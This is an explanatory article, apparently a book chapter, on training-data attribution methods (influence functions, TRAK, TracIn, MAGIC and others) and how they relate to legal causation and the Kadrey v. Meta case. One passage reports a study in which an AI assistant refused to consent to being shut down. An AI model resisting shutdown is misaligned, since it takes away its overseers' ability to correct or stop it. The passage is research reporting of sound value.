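Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test resembles leave-one-out, and both fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In the standard textbook case, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. American courts have generally refused to let both escape liability, and section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each fire as a cause.

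Legal theorists have a more general solution, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. Each dolphin article counts as a cause because adding it to the background data is enough to teach the model about the plan, while the background data alone is not enough.

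An expert could apply the NESS test by looking for any subset of the training data in which adding the article changes the model's answer. If extra data never makes the model lose the answer, such a subset exists exactly when the article's Shapley value is above zero. The test is very easy to pass, because an article that mattered in only one of a billion subsets would still count as a cause. A court would need another rule to exclude trivial causes.

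English law has a rule of that kind for some injuries. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines that his employer had failed to ventilate properly, and some from a source that wasn't the employer's fault. The House of Lords held that he needed to show only that the employer's fault had contributed materially, meaning more than negligibly, to the disease. The rule suits harm that builds up with each dose. A model's general writing ability may build up in the same way, since many books each improve it slightly, whereas knowledge of one fact is more like the house fire.

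| Legal rule | Experiment that fits it | Result for one dolphin article |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" causation | Leave-one-out | 0, so not a cause |
| "But for" causation, all three articles together | Group removal | 1 for the group, so the group is a cause |
| NESS | A search for any subset in which the article matters | A cause |
| Material contribution | Average effect over many subsets, compared with a threshold | 1/3 on the Shapley value, probably material |
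| Division of money between sources | Shapley value | 1/3 of the payment |

Whether courts will use these measures is unsettled, and the measures match the legal tests less closely than the table suggests. Under the "but for" test, for instance, a court imagines what would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, which may involve more than one document. If a developer copied all three articles unlawfully and the three publishers sued together, their lawyers could argue for a comparison with a model trained on none of the three. That argument would be harder for a publisher suing alone. If the developer had licensed the other two articles, it could reply that the model would have learned about the dolphins lawfully from those.

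### Randomness between training runs

Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. An expert can reuse the random seed, but removing an article may push the documents after it into different batches, and the two runs then diverge. The difference between one model trained with the article and one trained without it therefore reflects both the article's influence and chance.

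Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attribution should compare the whole range of models that training could produce with and without the data in question. If $\xi$ stands for all the random choices in a run, the expert compares the distribution of $f(D,\xi)$ with that of $f(D \setminus z,\xi)$. The usual measure is the difference between their averages, but removing some data could leave the average unchanged while making the results more or less variable. It could also change how often training produces a model with a rare fault.

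For a claimant, this creates a gap between the experiment and the claim. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster complains about one particular model, while the experiment concerns models that the developer might have trained. Say that 30% of models trained with a certain gossip site make the false statement, and 10% of models trained without it do. If the site never makes the statement less likely, the chance that the site was responsible in his case is

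$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.30} \approx 67\%.$$

That meets the ordinary civil standard. If 20% of the models without the site made the statement, the figure would be 33% and he would fall short. Some American courts reason similarly about toxic chemicals, and look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. An expert would need about 60 training runs with the site and 60 without to distinguish 30% from 10% reliably.

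Small effects require many more runs. Suppose a book raises a model's score on some test by $\delta = 0.06$ percentage points, and scores typically vary by $\sigma = 0.3$ points between otherwise identical runs. The number of runs needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 390.$$

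The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. With only one run in each group, the model trained without the book would score higher about 44% of the time, even though the book helps.

Meta has reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of processor time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 780 such runs would cost about $11 billion, so nobody will measure a single book's effect on a model of that size this way.

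Developers use shortcuts instead. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes how the company judged small datasets: it took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and finished training it on a mixture that included the new dataset at 30%. This is a sensible way to choose data, but it gives the dataset a much larger role than it would have in ordinary training. A court would need to know that before treating the result as the dataset's influence on the finished model.

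### Meta's tests with books

*Kadrey v. Meta*, the California case that Meta won on fair use in June 2025, is a rare court case with evidence from such experiments, most of it from Meta's own files. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta downloaded over two million books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in the autumn of 2022 to find out whether books were valuable as training data. An internal document proposed measuring performance with different amounts of LibGen data and using the results to "decide which licenses to buy for the actual model".

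The early results didn't favour buying. A Meta document quoted by the authors suing the company says that tests on LibGen fiction in December had shown a "negligible" upside, while the legal limitations were significant. The authors cited it to argue that Meta had copied millions of books without training Llama on those copies, and that a fair use defence based on training therefore couldn't cover them. The document is also good evidence for Meta that the books were worth little.

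Several months later Meta reversed its decision, downloaded LibGen again and trained on it. The authors' lawyers also obtained a 100-page digest that they say shows near-continuous tests on pirated datasets from March 2024 to February 2025.

Other ablations found larger effects. According to dev.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology news site, adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data improved Llama's result on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, by 4.5%, and adding only fiction improved it by 6%. The site also reports a gain of 5.5% on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

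If scores varied by only 0.3 points between runs, a gain of 4.5 points would be far too large to be luck. Oddly, though, fiction alone did better than fiction with other books. Perhaps the science and technology books took the place of something more useful, or perhaps scores varied by a point or more between runs. Repeating the runs would help settle this. Either way, simple subtraction can't divide the gain among the types of book, because it would give science and technology books a negative value.

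Meta's case in court relied on a much smaller unit, the single book. In a blog post of April 2025, the computer scientist Nick Vincent quotes a *Vanity Fair* report that one of Meta's expert witnesses said a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) omits the figure but cites its expert Lyle Ungar and calls any individual book's contribution to performance "infinitesimally small and negligible".

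Meta wanted to show that no market for licensing books as training data could form. If most authors hold the rights to their own books, a developer would have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of contracts, and if each book is worth almost nothing, those contracts would cost more than the books are worth. Meta added that the authors had offered no direct rebuttal.

### Objections to the 0.06% figure

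The AI researcher Lucas Beyer objected at the time that one can't interpret such a number without knowing how much results vary between experiments. He pointed out that model size, training length and benchmark details also matter. Vincent agrees with him. Researchers usually test models on 3,270 of BoolQ's 15,942 questions, and 0.06% of 3,270 is about two questions.

A change "no different from noise" can still be a real effect that the experiment could not separate from chance, as one would expect for almost any single book. If a million books together raised a score by 6 points, the average book would account for 0.000006 points. With a spread of 0.3 points between runs, detecting that would take about 39 billion runs in each group. The expert's result is therefore compatible with books, as a group, being either useless or very valuable.

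Multiplying this figure by the number of books also does not give their combined value. The figure is an upper limit, and at 0.06 points each, two million books would add 120,000 points on a test with a maximum score of 100.

Vincent mainly objects to using one book as the unit. He argues that the figure matters only if every author would bargain alone. The other extreme would be to treat everyone who ever wrote anything as one group and credit it with all of the model's performance. He considers both extremes unrealistic and would instead measure the value of economic sectors, firms or interest groups. He thinks no technical argument can determine the size of the group, because it depends on how well the people who created the data can organise.

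The authors replied similarly in a footnote, arguing that developers buy collective licences, so the marginal value of one book doesn't prevent a market. They also quoted Meta's estimate that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licences from collective rightsholders.

Their filing contains an even better example of the problem with marginal value, which is that developers who have copied almost everything can honestly show that any one item adds very little. In June 2024, a Meta strategy document proposed comparing publishers' catalogues with the books Meta had already taken from Anna's Archive, a collection of pirate libraries, and then approaching only the publishers with the most missing titles. A book Meta already had was worth nothing to it at the margin, just as removing one of three dolphin articles changes nothing.

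### What the judge did with the evidence

In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited Ungar's declaration for the point that models work better with more high-quality text. He used this to decide that copying whole books was reasonable, since a whole book does more to train a model than half of one. The paragraphs he cited include those that Meta relied on to call a single book negligible, but the ruling doesn't mention the 0.06% figure or give the results of Meta's ablations.

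That helped Meta on the third fair use factor, which concerns the amount copied. But as Chhabria noted, the same argument hurt Meta on the fourth and most important factor, the effect on the market for the original works. If books make a model better, they probably also make it better at producing books that compete with them. Meta had to argue both that each book contributed almost nothing and that it needed to copy every book in full. Both can be true, but only because the benefit comes from the books as a group.

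Chhabria found the dispute over licensing value irrelevant. Authors can always say that they lost the fee for the use they are suing over, so counting that loss would decide every case in their favour. He therefore didn't have to determine what one book was worth. But he rejected the claim that a licensing market couldn't develop. He observed that even if a single book is worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license many at once.

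He thought such cases could be decided by the harm of market dilution, in which a model floods the market with competing works that don't copy any particular book. He said the right comparison for this harm is with "a world where LLMs weren't trained on copyrighted books", rather than a world without language models. An ablation would therefore remove all copyrighted books, not just those by the thirteen authors, and keep the public domain ones. This follows from the fourth factor, which considers what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A legal rule can therefore sometimes determine which group of works to remove, although Vincent is right that no technical argument can.

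Even with the right group, Meta's benchmark results would have been weak evidence of dilution, because answering yes/no questions is a poor test of whether a model can write a romance novel that people would buy. A better experiment would train one model with copyrighted books and one without, have both write novels, and test which ones readers preferred. Meta had apparently done part of this work already. The authors suing Meta say that it developed "non-LibGen" models, which they cited to show that it didn't need pirated books.

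Even without such an experiment, Chhabria was willing to accept that books as a group had a substantial influence. He found "plenty of evidence" that training on them improves a model's creativity and its ability to write long texts, and he thought a model limited to public domain books would probably lag well behind. He also quoted a Meta employee who called books the best resource the team could think of. For a claim about a group this large, ordinary documents and testimony may persuade a judge without a controlled experiment.

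The authors lost because they hadn't connected that influence to sales. They hadn't raised market dilution in their complaint and offered no evidence of how the threat to their books would differ if Meta had been unable to copy them. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. The authors objected that he had looked at only eight weeks of sales rankings on one website. Meta bore the burden of proving fair use, but Chhabria held that its evidence was enough when the authors had offered only speculation. He added that this conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

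## Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the result of an ablation from gradients, mostly those of the finished model, so an expert doesn't have to retrain the model repeatedly. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, and later researchers have tried to make them more accurate or less computationally demanding for larger networks.

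### From a small nudge to a formula

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training item $z$. Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ items:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

At this lowest point the gradient $\nabla J(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because a tiny change in any weight makes no difference to the average loss.

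Now give one item, $z$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. The lowest point moves to a new position $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives the speed at which the lowest point moves:

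$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry gives how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight changes, so the table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. One item can't pull the lowest point far in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because the loss on the other items would soon rise, but the same pull has a large effect where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this difference. For example, a pull of 1 moves the lowest point by 0.01 if the curvature is 100, and by 10 if it is 0.1.

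Each item starts with a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel, and the weights change by about

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The parties care about the model's behaviour, not its weights. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour in dispute, which researchers call the query. It could be the model's loss on a sentence about dolphins. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives

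$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

From right to left, the training gradient gives the direction in which the item pulls the weights, the inverse Hessian adjusts how far they move, and the query gradient converts that movement into a change in the answer.

### Removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3, 10

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with the loss $L(x,\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for an item is $\theta - x$, and the Hessian is 1.

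For the 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the mean by $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$. The mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the true change is $-2$.

The query is the loss on the number 2, which starts at $\tfrac12(4-2)^2 = 2$. The query gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$, so the estimated change is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. The true loss falls from 2 to 0, a change of $-2$.

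| After removing the 10 | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.5 | −2 |
| Loss on the number 2 | −3 | −2 |

The estimated change in the mean is too small because the formula divides by four when only three numbers remain. The estimated change in the loss is too large because the formula extends the initial slope in a straight line, while the actual loss flattens as $\theta$ approaches 2. The formula therefore predicts a final loss of $-1$, which is impossible for a squared error.

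The estimate's error nearly disappears when the removed item is a tiny part of the data. With 1,000 copies of each number, removing a single 10 changes the mean by $-0.0015$, and the estimate matches to six decimal places. But if an expert adds up the separate estimates for removing all 1,000 tens, she again gets $-1.5$, when the true change is $-2$.

Experts can also report the same result with different signs. The formula gives the change in loss when the item is removed, which is $-3$. If influence is defined as the loss with the item minus the loss without it, it is $+3$, which means that the 10 raised the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows Koh and Liang in reporting the effect of extra weight, without dividing by $n$, which gives $+12$. The sign also reverses if the query is the probability of an answer instead of the loss on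 it. An expert report that calls an article's score "positive" therefore has to state what a positive score means.

### Making the calculation feasible

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes, and inverting it would be even harder. Koh and Liang avoided building the full matrix by computing only the product of its inverse and one query gradient, in repeated small steps. For a large model, this can take thousands of steps per query, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

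*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied an approximation called EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear functions of its weights, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight combines an input signal with an error signal passed back from the output. EK-FAC treats these signals as statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's full table of curvature values with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from a trillion to two million. EK-FAC then corrects the estimate by measuring the curvature again along directions determined by the smaller tables.

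Grosse and colleagues also saved time by computing scores only for the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. One of their two ways to limit the search kept only passages that shared distinctive words with the query, so it could exclude an article that conveyed the same information to the model in other words without ever scoring it.

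Another approach compresses the gradients. A gradient has one entry for every weight, but multiplying it by a random matrix reduces it to perhaps 20,000 numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results), which the scores depend on. The Hessian shrinks to 20,000 rows, small enough for a computer to invert.

TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final weights. It then compresses the gradients, applies a formula for removing one item from a linear model, and averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, found that the removal formula adds little error. In the example with four numbers, the full formula corrects $-1.5$ to exactly $-2$, but TRAK's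 developers left that correction out because it hardly mattered in practice. The linear approximation and the compression can both distort the scores badly.

Even so, Tong and colleagues show that TRAK can still distinguish training items with very large influence from those with very little. Their main proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training items and require further conditions on the data and the loss. If the result carries over to a commercial model, an expert could use TRAK to argue that an article was among the strong influences on an answer, but not that it ranked third instead of thirtieth.

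LoGra compresses a layer's input signal and error signal separately before combining them, so it never computes the full gradient. If it reduces 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 64 each, it stores 4,096 numbers per item instead of a million. It also treats the two signals as independent, as EK-FAC does.

TrackStar adjusts each compressed gradient for curvature and then rescales it to a fixed length, so that a few items with very large gradients don't dominate every list of results. But the length also reflects how strongly an item changed the weights, so the rescaled score no longer estimates the size of the item's effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used the same rescaling and found that it favoured very short fragments containing a relevant name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

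Deng and colleagues recommend storing the compressed gradients, so that each later query needs only quick dot products. A tool such as Nautival's Traceprop saves gradients during training, which could help in court because the record would exist before the dispute began. But in its tests on large models, Nautival tracked only small layers added for fine-tuning, and such records can't trace an answer to a pretraining article.

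### Following the effect through training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, does without the Hessian. If an item's gradient points in a similar direction to the query gradient, then the shift in the weights that lowers the loss on the item also lowers the loss on the query $q$. TracIn adds up these effects over versions of the model, called checkpoints, that the developer saved during training:

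$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A positive total means that the item helped the model predict the query.

The formula leaves out the effect of later training on each shift. Suppose the developer trains the one-number model with a learning rate of 0.1, using one item per step. Each later step shrinks an earlier shift by 10%, so after 50 steps only 0.5% of it remains, but TracIn still counts the full shift as the item's influence. If the loss were a hundred times flatter, 95% would remain. TracIn therefore tends to overstate the influence of early shifts in directions where the loss curves sharply.

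Unrolling methods trace each shift through all the later updates. Doing this exactly requires storing the model's state at every step, which takes an enormous amount of space. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, introduces SOURCE, a method that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent. SOURCE needs only a handful of checkpoints. It estimates an average over the possible orders of the data, so it doesn't depend on knowing which batch contained the disputed article.

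*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. Each item has a weight of 1 in the training loss, and the derivative measures how the model's output on the query would change if that weight changed slightly. The method works backwards through the training run, from the last update to the first, and adds up each item's contribution at every step that used it. It builds on a technique from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) for computing such derivatives on large training runs.

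MAGIC still approximates the effect of removing an item by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would also predict a change of $-3$ in the loss, because the derivative in that example was already exact. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions become less accurate as the expert removes more data.

Unlike most other methods, MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, then estimates how this particular model would have turned out without the item. That suits the man whom a chatbot called a fraudster, because his complaint is about one particular model. But the method works only if training is "smooth", meaning that small changes in how heavily each item is weighted don't produce wildly different results. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. An expert could often construct a smooth version, but if she had to retrain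 the developer's model that way, she would be testing a different model from the one that made the statement.

MAGIC also needs a separate pass back through the training run for every query, and each pass takes more computation than the original training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining queries. A single pass can measure a weighted mixture of many queries, and a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate each query's scores. A publisher with 1,000 disputed outputs could save a great deal of computation this way, though the individual scores would be approximate again.

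These methods need different records, and a developer may not have kept all of them.

| Method | Records needed besides the training data |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC, LoGra, TrackStar | The final weights |
| TRAK | The final weights, and preferably several comparable models or checkpoints |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from each stage, learning rates and the number of steps |
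| MAGIC | Code, settings, starting weights and the exact order of the data |

If the developer kept only the final model and the data, the expert can't use the methods that follow training most closely.

### Assumptions open to attack in court

The derivation assumes that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss, and a cross-examiner could challenge that assumption. Large networks have many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any lowest point. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, the Hessian may then show no curvature in some directions or downward curvature in others. The formula would divide by zero in the flat directions and predict movement the wrong way in those that curve downwards.

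The usual remedy is to use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no downward curvature, and to add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Adding this constant, called damping, matters most where the loss is nearly flat. If the curvature is 0.001, a pull of 1 moves the weights by about 91 with $\lambda = 0.01$, but by only about 10 with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the curvature is 100, the choice of $\lambda$ makes almost no difference. Changing $\lambda$ can therefore reorder the articles as well as shrink their scores, so a cross-examiner should ask the expert how many values she tried.

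Deng and colleagues note that $\lambda$ is hard to choose without a known right answer. SOURCE at least gives a reason for one value. If an expert treats the whole run as a single segment, the method comes close to an ordinary influence function with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta K},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ the number of steps. A run of 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would give $\lambda = 0.01$. An expert who fixed $\lambda$ this way before looking at any scores would be much harder to accuse of picking a convenient number.

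The derivation also covers only small changes to the training data. Removing one article among hundreds of millions is a small change, but removing a newspaper's whole archive may not be. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss events such as a model forming a complex internal mechanism or reorganising how it represents information. If the archive had caused such an event, the slope of the loss at the end of training might not reveal it.

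Experts usually score a group by adding up its members' scores, which fails for overlapping items such as the three interchangeable dolphin articles. Each article's influence function score would be close to zero, and so would the sum. A developer's expert could present that sum as proof that the three publishers' work didn't matter. MAGIC has the same problem because it also adds up scores.

Finally, the basic formula assumes one training stage with one loss, while a chatbot goes through several. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind a lonely computer called Hal. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the researchers computed influence on the pretrained model, so their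 result can't show whether the assistant learned to refuse from science fiction or from a dialogue in the fine-tuning data. SOURCE can trace the effect of pretraining data through a later fine-tuning segment.

### The question influence functions do answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that in deep networks the estimates often fail to predict the result of retraining. They disagree that this makes the estimates worthless. They split the mismatch into five parts:

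| Source of mismatch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained model |
| Damping | The added constant keeps the weights close to where they were |
| Unfinished training | Further training would also improve the model on other data, which has nothing to do with the removed item |
| Straight-line approximation | The formula replaces a curve with its slope |
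| Numerical shortcuts | The software only approximates the inverse Hessian |

The researchers removed random items one at a time from models that ranged from simple classifiers to a small language model. In the neural networks, the first three sources caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks how the weights would change if someone took the trained model and made it worse at predicting one item, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. In symbols, the new weights minimise

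$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the weights at the end of training, whether or not training was complete. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the prediction on item $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last one penalises moving the weights.

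Without damping, the PBRF moves the mean of the four numbers from 4 to 2, exactly as removing the 10 does. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it moves the mean only to 2.8. The damped influence function gives 3, which is close to 2.8, but the move from 4 to 3 is only half the true change. An expert could truthfully testify that her estimate came close to the PBRF, and a judge might wrongly conclude that it also came close to the result of removing the 10.

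The PBRF is useful to an engineer looking for mislabelled examples, who wants to know which items the trained model depends on and may not care what a fresh training run would produce. Bae and colleagues even prefer it to retraining where a developer stopped training early, because continued training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed item. But a "but for" test of legal causation concerns a model whose developer never had the article, while the PBRF describes a finished model adjusted to predict the article less well. An expert who relies on the PBRF would have to explain why the adjusted model is a good guide to the one that would have been trained without the article.

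When an expert says that her method is accurate, opposing counsel should ask what she compared it with. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF and acknowledge that they don't address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses the PBRF as its standard when studying the combined influence of several items. Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the software approximates it well, but showing that the software predicts what the developer would otherwise have built would require a comparison with retrained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

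Another defence of influence functions, made by Mlodozeniec and Reid in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, is that training is random and the formula describes how removing data shifts the range of models it might produce. They show that, if training runs long enough, unrolling and influence functions converge, even when the loss has many lowest points. In their view, influence functions often appeared to match retraining poorly in earlier comparisons because researchers averaged over too few runs. The convergence result answers the objection about a single lowest point, but it applies to a range of possible models, whereas a lawsuit concerns one particular model.

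### Similarity and word overlap

Some tools find "sources" for an answer by searching for similar text, without estimating how the answer would change if the model had been trained without that text. BM25, a standard search engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Other tools convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for similar lists.

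BM25 would rank Like Company's article highly for Gemini's dolphin summary whether or not Google had trained on it, because the calculation doesn't involve Gemini. BM25 can show that the two texts are similar, which may help with a claim that the output copies the article, but not that the article changed the output.

GradSim, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, falls somewhere in between. It leaves the Hessian out of the influence formula and compares only the directions of the query gradient and the training gradient. Its scores depend on the model, but it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. A high score means that training the model on the article at the time of the test would have pushed it towards the answer. It does not show that the model would have answered differently without the article.

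None of these scores proves that a text was in the training set. Anyone with the weights can compute a gradient for a text the developer never used and put it into the influence formula. Grosse and colleagues describe their method as estimating the effect of adding a passage to the training set. A publisher who obtained a high score for the dolphin article would still have to show that Google had trained on it.

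But word overlap can be better at finding relevant documents. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for training sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", BM25 did better than every gradient method they tried. They also cite earlier work in which BM25 beat TrackStar at finding documents that state a given fact. The gradient methods may still have been right about influence, since a document can state a fact that the model would have learned anyway.

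## How accurate the estimates are on large models

When researchers fine-tune a model briefly on a small dataset, the best influence method now predicts almost perfectly what happens when they retrain it without some of the data. The same method did little better than chance on a full training run from scratch, even though the model had only 86 million weights. Nobody appears to have checked such predictions on a model as large as those behind commercial chatbots.

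### Early tests

In 2017 Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small image classifier. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested a wider range of networks, from tiny ones that classify iris flowers to large ones trained on photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on whether training penalised large weights, and it varied a lot from one test image to the next. An expert who has checked a method on some of a model's outputs could therefore still be wrong about the output in dispute.

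In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to much larger language models, with up to 52 billion weights. In the smallest model they tested, the most influential passages often just shared words with the query. In the largest, they were more often related to it by theme, and influence carried over better between languages. The scores were also oddly sensitive to word order, falling almost to zero when a passage contained the same two phrases as the query but in the opposite order.

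These patterns are plausible, and later experiments have confirmed that language models often fail to learn a fact in reverse. But Anthropic's researchers didn't retrain the 52-billion-weight model to check the scores. Their study shows that the calculation is possible at that size, but provides much less evidence about how accurate it is.

### The best scores so far

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, on Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion weights. They fine-tuned it on example instructions, repeated the fine-tuning with a random 1% of the examples missing, and compared the new losses with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation between the two (the LDS) was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than random guessing.

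Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Bergson*, using an open-source library of attribution methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, and retrained it 400 times. The last column of the table converts their correlations into how often a method would correctly identify which of two retrained models has the lower loss on a passage. Guessing would be right half the time. The conversion assumes that the results follow a bell curve.

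| Method | LDS | Right about which model does better |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 57% |

Anthropic used the EK-FAC approximation in 2023. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's models, which differ in size and training. A method with a low LDS may also still identify a few passages with very large influence, because the LDS depends on the combined effect of many examples, most of which matter very little. But an expert who relied on EK-FAC to rank a thousand ordinary articles would have little support from this test.

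The comparison also somewhat favours MAGIC, because Quirke and colleagues followed Ilyas and Engstrom in changing only the data between runs, and SOURCE isn't designed to predict one particular run.

MAGIC needs a separate pass for every query, so Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy an expert loses by making fewer passes. On a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 excerpts from children's stories, the exact scores had an LDS of 0.995. The best version using fewer passes had an LDS of 0.55 with 100 passes for 500 queries, and 0.39 with 50 passes. The exact scores were less accurate on an image classifier, with an LDS of 0.91 when the researchers removed 1% of the training data and 0.78 when they removed 5%.

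### Long training runs

All of MAGIC's best results on language models come from fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As the calculation worked backwards through the training run of the 86-million-weight model, its numbers grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At 0.5% per step, a number grows by a factor of about $10^{38}$ in 17,500 steps, which is close to the largest value that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The run had 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

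Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure is based on 12 retrained models, which is too few to distinguish either from zero.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, trained each for another 100 steps, and attributed only those steps. The typical LDS was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so length may not be the only cause. A stretch of 100 steps is about 0.3% of the smaller model's full run. An expert could use attribution over such a stretch to show how an article affected the model shortly after the model was trained on it, but a lawsuit usually concerns the finished model.

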